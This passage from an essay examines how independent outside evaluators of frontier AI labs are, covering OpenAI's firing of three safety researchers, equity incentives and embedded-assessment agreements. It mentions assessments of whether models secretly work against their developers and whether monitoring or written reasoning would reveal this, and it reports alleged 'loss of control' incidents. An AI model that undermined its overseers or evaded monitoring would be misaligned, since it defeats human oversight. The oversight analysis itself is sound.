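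Security staff interviewed the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help analyse the Hugging Face records. Some of the three had exchanged messages with him on Signal, an encrypted app, and had set them to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the researchers into separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

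The three fired researchers each reported being given a different reason. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing. In the post, quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), he added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email.

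Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking the information behind the article and say that it damaged their own campaign. According to the letter, OpenAI was still working out its rules during the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

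They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, to avoid making its models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules on how employees may work with safety organisations. They also warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

OpenAI replied on October 9. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, its research leaders said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. They also said investigators had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not explain what the breach was. They wrote that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and had supported the researchers' work and their willingness to challenge ideas. The company also told the broadcaster NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according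 to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

A spokeswoman later told the *Journal* that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, which makes it harder to understand what Wang did wrong. Greenblatt denied leaking confidential information to The Information.

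The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. That has not happened so far. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on November 16. It is unconfirmed whether any of the three researchers has sued or made an official complaint.

### Discipline or retaliation?

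Much of the evidence fits either explanation. People who campaign for closer work with outsiders also talk to outsiders more than their colleagues do, so an honest leak investigation would probably reach them early. But a company that wanted to get rid of its critics could use the same investigation to look for a breach, and would have a good chance of finding one if its rules were as unsettled as the researchers claim.

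Wiblin thinks the reasons OpenAI gave the three were weak and probably pretexts, partly because they differed even though the meetings were simultaneous. That is suspicious, but one investigation can uncover three employees who broke different rules. By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition to pace AI development, so the company did not dismiss everyone who spoke out. It could still have singled out the most effective campaigners.

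Both sides also have an interest in being believed. The researchers have careers to protect, while OpenAI has trade secrets and a reputation for safety. OpenAI may have good reasons for saying so little, since publishing the evidence could expose confidential designs or private messages. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi accepts that there may be legal and ethical obstacles to saying more. But a lab that had retaliated could give the same reasons for its silence.

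OpenAI faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The earlier dispute makes it more reasonable to ask for evidence in the later case, although it does not show what happened there.

An independent reviewer could learn a lot without publishing anyone's messages. She would need to see the policies in force that summer and whatever the investigators believed the three had disclosed. It would also help to know what happened to the other employees security staff interviewed. If some of them had used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, OpenAI would have to explain the difference. The Safety and Security Committee, which received the researchers' letter, could appoint such a reviewer, but it is unconfirmed whether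 the committee has looked into the case.

Employees who stayed at OpenAI can't easily tell what happened either. Korbak said some had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, an evaluator who doesn't know what they did wrong may decide it is safest to say less. Wang, quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, worried that employees would be too frightened to tell outside auditors "what's really going on".

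### Do shares make employees speak up or stay quiet?

Labs often give their staff shares so that they benefit when the company does well. Shares could also encourage employees to report dangers, because a disaster might make those shares worthless. And an employee who has already sold a few million dollars' worth can afford to resign.

However, staff usually have a stronger financial reason to stay silent than to object. Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of shares and will receive another $3 million of shares only if she stays at the lab. If a delay lowers the share price by 1%, her $5 million of shares loses $50,000 on paper. If she thinks there is a 2% chance that releasing the model will cause a disaster that halves the share price, her expected loss from the release is also $50,000. But if she objects and the lab dismisses her, she loses $3 million. Because the two $50,000 losses offset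 each other, she has almost no financial reason to object, and the risk of dismissal gives her a strong reason not to.

More than a thousand employees of leading labs did sign the pacing petition, though joining a thousand colleagues is much safer than opposing a particular launch alone. Wiblin argues that companies listen to such protests because they fear losing talented staff, which gives employees more power as a group than individually.

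Others have given up money to speak freely. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had given up his equity so that he could criticise the company. Zvi's *AI #195* notes that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about AI, has pledged to donate his. Equity does not silence everyone, but it is hard to tell how many people it does silence, because those who keep quiet to protect their shares rarely say so.

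Objectors also tend to leave. Transformer identified four OpenAI employees who appeared not to have signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return: Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Jan Leike. All four had left by May 2024, for different reasons. When people like them leave, the lab loses some of the staff most likely to question its next release, and those who remain have fewer friends to support them if they object.

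A lab could reduce the financial risk of raising safety concerns without taking away anyone's shares. If it dismissed an employee soon after she raised a safety concern, it could hold her unvested shares until an outside director reviewed the case, and give them to her if the director found that the concern had contributed to her dismissal. Some employees might raise a weak concern just to protect their shares, so the director would also need the power to reject claims made in bad faith.

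## Outside evaluators and the rules on their independence

Outside evaluators who conclude that a model is too dangerous to release do not lose unvested shares or have to face colleagues on the product team. They may also question things that staff take for granted, as METR did when it found Anthropic's survey of 16 employees too weak to support the company's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6.

The lab usually decides whether an outside evaluator gets access, what she can examine and whether she can return. If she upsets its leaders, she may lose the access her work depends on. On Davis's account of conflicts of interest, this makes her judgement less reliable even if she owns no shares in the lab.

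### What evaluators need from the labs

Even a government evaluator depends on a lab for access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that outside testers it brought in had confirmed that the safeguards blocked all verified high-severity attempts to misuse the model for hacking. The institute had the expertise to check this claim and nothing to gain from the launch, but it could not run the tests it needed.

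A lab can also control what evaluators publish. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers know that OpenAI could have objected to a criticism but don't know whether it did.

Some of the pressure on evaluators is harder to see. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledges that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Evaluators have good reasons not to publish weak claims, but one that didn't need the companies' goodwill might have contested more of the redactions. METR stands by its conclusions and wants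 clearer standards for what companies must disclose in future.

Paying assessors creates a similar problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's general approach to outside testing. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing agency that summarised the policy, OpenAI may pay assessors or subsidise their computing costs, but does not tie payment to their results. This removes the most direct incentive to please the lab, but an assessor who wants another contract still has a reason to do so.

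METR has declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Evaluators that refuse labs' money usually need donors instead. Donors who worry about AI may prefer alarming findings, which would bias an evaluator against release. Donors can also own shares in a lab. If Anthropic's co-founders gave some of their pledged wealth to evaluators, those evaluators could benefit from a rise in Anthropic's share price even if the company itself paid them nothing.

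The field is also small, and people move between labs and the organisations that assess them. Mikita Balesni worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, before he joined OpenAI. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI before he launched AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

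None of these ties shows that anyone is biased. A former employee may know exactly where a lab's tests are weak, and may be harsher than a stranger if she left on bad terms. The prospect of a future job is probably more worrying, because labs can pay far more than nonprofits and evaluators rarely have to disclose that they hope to work for a lab.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI labs and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These embedded evaluators would have access to some of a lab's internal models, data and staff.

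The negotiations were difficult. Reuters reported that both companies sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared that findings might reveal trade secrets. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a later Reuters report published by NDTV, explains that this is hard to settle because information a company considers valuable intellectual property may also be relevant to a model's risks. METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

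Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day, October 15. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

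METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. METR is in a much stronger position here than it was when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI in June.

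METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is creating three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve it |
| Second | More internal information | No approval necessary; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar rights to the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, and Anthropic may later give it more access and more freedom to publish. That prospect gives SecureBio a reason to make a good impression on the company it is reviewing, though it may be reasonable to make a new evaluator show that it can protect secrets before it sees more of them.

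Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station permanently inside large banks. But Anthropic chose METR and invited it in, so METR lacks the independence of a bank examiner, who works for a public authority and whom the bank can neither choose nor remove.

Six people also can't look at everything. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's internal documents. Krell says that large banks get teams of examiners who rotate. Rotation would matter for METR too, because people who share an office with a lab's risk team for months will probably become friends with some of its members, which could make a harsh report harder to write.

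### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four study alignment, or whether a model does what its developers intend, but each has a different assignment.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Duration | Publication |
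|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Four months | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during that run, records of its behaviour, and monitoring data | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
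| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks | One public report; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Unconfirmed | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

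Apollo Research will send a team of six, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will examine whether training rewards a model for undermining the people and systems that control it, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it occurs when staff use the models, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it.

thezvi quotes Apollo's terms on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affected its conclusions. It can also publish something that an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

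This last rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes. It could also keep a true and important warning out of the report if only one employee knew about the problem. Apollo could tell readers that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but readers wouldn't know what.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the clearest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will start in early December, and neither they nor the organisation will take payment for the pilot. OpenAI will provide computing power, devices and a temporary workspace. Each team member needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest.

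Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the SSC, or go directly to the SSC if that route fails.

The SSC will also receive the unredacted report, which could make the committee less dependent on what OpenAI's staff tell it. The public will get less, since Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because OpenAI's July incidents involved at least two unreleased models.

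Goodfire's assignment looks more like consulting than auditing. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor training, find faults and improve alignment, and those researchers are the main audience for its work. This may improve safety more than another critical report would, but it gives outsiders little basis for deciding whether to trust a release.

Goodfire also has ties to both labs. Thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's leaders value their independence, but they might still want to keep a sale of that size possible, which could bias them toward OpenAI. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in a 2025 funding round, which could bias them toward Anthropic instead.

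### Does OpenAI's programme keep Altman's promise?

Altman promised "employee-like access", but the November agreements don't provide it. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR proposed. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR argued in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

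The restrictions on talking to staff may matter most. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

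Under this rule, an engineer who thinks her manager has misrepresented a test result can't privately tell an Apollo evaluator, because OpenAI would find out before the two could discuss the details. After the October dismissals, she might well decide not to try. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally, but neither would protect her identity.

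Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, said that in his last week there he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all after Altman's public promise. He has a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support his basic point.

OpenAI argues in its defence that nobody has yet agreed on standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also points out that assessors will see some of its most sensitive models and tools. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, which includes source code, training data and discussions with the responsible engineers. A narrow investigation can still find something important, and an evaluator who studies one training run for months may understand it better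 than six people with access to the whole company.

The agreements are weakest on the decision to release a model. Thezvi observes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment in early 2027 that would include information on how test results affect release decisions. Until then, an assessor might find that a safeguard is poor without learning who approved it or whether that person was a friend of the engineer who built it.

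The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what investigators can miss on a short visit. According to Mother Jones, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The investigators published these limits, but more time and people would have been better.

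### Which ties disqualify a reviewer

Anthropic publishes a conflict-of-interest test for reviewers of its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and everyone above them in the organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. These people also must not live with, or have a family or romantic relationship with, anyone at Anthropic. The policy also requires reviewers to have incentives to be candid and expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must approve the choice of reviewer.

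Including managers is sensible, because an evaluator might soften a report if her boss were married to an Anthropic executive. But the test doesn't mention close friendships, past jobs at Anthropic or plans to work there. Two people who shared a house for years would apparently pass once one of them moved out. The policy also warns against reviewers whose revenue and reputation depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a reviewer that gets most of its income from them could still qualify.

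Anthropic's rules for embedded evaluators may be stricter on money. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that these evaluators must be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and receiving no funding from it. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, which has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. Accenture benefits when customers trust Anthropic's models, although Faculty's evaluators may have no connection with the partnership.

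The conflict-of-interest test applies to every external review of a Risk Report, but Anthropic doesn't have to commission a review for every report. It must do so only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can also request a review. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust getting it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. A review may therefore appear after Anthropic's executives have approved the release.

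Once they start, reviewers can publish disagreements with Anthropic's reasoning, assess its redactions and criticise its conduct during the review, as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". A cooling-off period usually prevents someone from moving between an auditor and the company it audits for a set time. Anthropic's published test doesn't cover such moves. The value of a cooling-off period depends on how long it lasts and whether it applies when the lab tries to recruit evaluators as well as when evaluators apply to the lab.

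Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. Transluce has an Independence and Transparency Policy and will report on its OpenAI pilot using AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Reporting these conditions lets readers compare assessments. It would help if evaluators also published, without names, how many of their staff own shares in a lab, used to work at one, or live with someone who works at one.

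### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in India provides much stronger evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Heavily polluting factories in Gujarat had to submit an annual pollution audit, and each factory hired its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports on a two-year test of a different system at 473 plants, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

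About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. At the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate team back-checked the auditors by repeating a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

The researchers then compared the audits with independent measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (tiny particles of soot and dust), but the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers that let their customers pass.

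Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the factory was not paying them, so the improvement did not come from choosing more honest auditors. The factories also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mostly because the worst polluters improved.

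The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much each one affected the results. Random assignment might achieve little if nobody checked the auditors' work, for example, or the back-checks might have been enough by themselves. But the experiment shows that outside auditors can be almost useless when the companies they audit choose and pay them.

### Applying the same reforms to AI

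AI evaluation has not fully adopted any of these reforms. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and no central pool pays the evaluators. Transluce has chosen to work without a fee, but OpenAI still decides which evaluators return in 2027.

Random assignment would be harder for AI than for factories because few organisations can test whether a frontier model is hiding its abilities, whereas Gujarat had many auditors who could measure smoke from a chimney. A public body could still keep a list of qualified evaluators, exclude those with close ties to the lab being evaluated and choose at random from the rest. Labs could pay for the evaluations through a common fund, contributing in proportion to their revenue. Evaluators would then have less reason to please a particular lab, because the lab couldn't reward them with more work.

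Back-checks would be easier to introduce. OpenAI has given each of its four assessors a different question, which covers more topics but makes it harder for them to check one another's results. It could ask two of them to examine the same safeguard separately. Government institutes could also repeat some private evaluations, if labs gave them the access that the UK's institute lacked with GPT-5.5.

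As a rough illustration, suppose a favourable report would bring an evaluator $1 million in future work, and a second team repeats 20% of evaluations and always detects a dishonest one. The evaluator would profit from dishonesty unless getting caught would cost it more than $5 million, since 20% of $5 million is $1 million. Losing its reputation might cost an evaluator that much. But labs release only a few major models a year, so a random 20% sample could easily miss every important case. It would be better to check every evaluation of a model near a dangerous threshold.

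The biggest difference from Gujarat is that pollution has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, which a model's danger lacks. Two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model would give a terrorist meaningful help, so a second evaluation doesn't always show whether the first was dishonest, mistaken or reasonable. Back-checks would work best for questions with clear answers, such as whether a known attack gets past a safeguard.

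Technical methods can also reduce a lab's control over some tests. MINT Lab describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark that uses secure computation to let an evaluator test a model without showing the developer the questions. Google DeepMind researchers wrote of such work that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Hiding the questions prevents a lab from training its model to pass a particular test, but it doesn't help with matters that require interviews or internal records, such as why an executive approved a release despite a poor score.

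AVERI's *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels and argues that credible audits need deep access. These levels could stop a lab from presenting a six-week review of selected tests as a full audit. They would be more useful if each level also set requirements for who chooses and pays the auditor, since auditors in Gujarat could visit the factories and still filed false reports.

### What the law requires of outside evaluators

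Most of the current rules require labs to report on outside evaluation or to arrange it themselves. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess the catastrophic risks of a new frontier model, but doesn't require them to hire such evaluators.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) goes further. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, unless a model is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find a suitable evaluator. The code suggests a public call lasting 20 business days as one way to look for evaluators.

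Under this code, the company picks the evaluator and normally pays for the work. The evaluator must not depend on the company financially, operationally or for its management, and must be free from the company's control when reaching conclusions. That would exclude a subsidiary, and probably a firm that gets most of its income from the company. The definition doesn't specifically mention marriages, friendships or former jobs, so it is narrower on personal ties than Anthropic's policy.

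Under the EU code, an evaluator can't stop a release, but public officials can act on its findings. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. Experts appointed by the Commission would be more like bank examiners than evaluators invited by a lab are, because the lab would have no say in choosing them.

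California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. The attorney general would have had to consider each organisation's independence from the AI industry before designating it. Certification would have given developers a defence in some lawsuits, but it was voluntary, so they could have released models without it. Developers could also have chosen the most lenient organisation, much as Gujarat's factories could choose an obliging auditor.

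AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would have required auditors to register with a state agency from 2027 and given the public a way to report misconduct. A register makes it easier to find out that an auditor has a bad record, but the lab can still choose whichever registered auditor it prefers, and the auditor gets no power over a release. It is unconfirmed how far later versions of the two bills kept these terms, or what Illinois's SB 315 requires of auditors.

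Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which includes a commitment to independent assessment of their safety controls. OpenAI cites it as one reason for its November programme. NDTV Profit reports that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it gives auditors no legal power to stop a launch. It is unconfirmed whether the accord sets rules on who pays the auditors or which personal ties disqualify them.

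Public authorities can also go to court. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in the week the company announced its four assessors. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and that the company put growth ahead of safety. These claims are unproven, but the state can ask a court to order OpenAI to hand over documents and its staff to testify. Transluce can only ask for more access and publish that OpenAI refused.
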